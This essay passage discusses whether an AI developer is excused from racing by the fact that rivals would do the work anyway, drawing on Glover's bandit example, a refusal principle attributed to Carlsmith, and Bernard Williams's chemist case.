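A company that stopped might also change the politics of AI. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, Google's research probably lost little directly, but governments and other researchers took the danger more seriously. A leading developer that gave up its revenue for the same reason would be harder to dismiss, because nobody could ask why it was building the thing it warned about. This counts against the fear that a developer loses its influence by stopping. It would probably have considerable influence for some months, then less and less as its knowledge went out of date.

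### "Someone else will do it" as an excuse

Even if rivals would do the work anyway, that may not excuse a developer for doing it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred plates. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a tiny contribution to a large harm counts as a fraction of that harm, even if nobody can perceive it. So a developer that adds a little to a danger created by several companies can't treat its share as nothing.

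A different excuse is that someone else would do the harm anyway. Suppose that whenever a bandit stays at home, another takes his place and eats the same beans. The villagers lose their lunch either way, so someone who judges acts only by their results has to accept the excuse. But it covers only the harm the replacement would have done. If rivals would take up 60% of the work a developer gave up, the developer remains responsible for the other 40%. The developer also has to count side effects, such as the example it sets and the ideas it gives away.

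Some people don't judge acts only by results. Glover discussed a principle he named after the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who urged people to refuse to take part in lies even if lies came to rule the world. Carlsmith gives a similar reason for dropping out of the race: a developer may decide that it must not be the one to destroy humanity, even if somebody else is going to. Coxon's refusal to contribute to the race fits this principle, and it doesn't depend on estimating what rivals would do. Carlsmith also mentions acting as you hope everyone in your position would act, even if you don't expect them to.

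The usual objection is that this protects the refuser's conscience but leaves other people worse off. In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, a chemist called George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he turns it down, the job will go to a keener man who will work faster. Williams did not think it obvious that George should accept. A careful developer is in much the same position, but has to guess who would take its place and how keen they would be, which George has been told.
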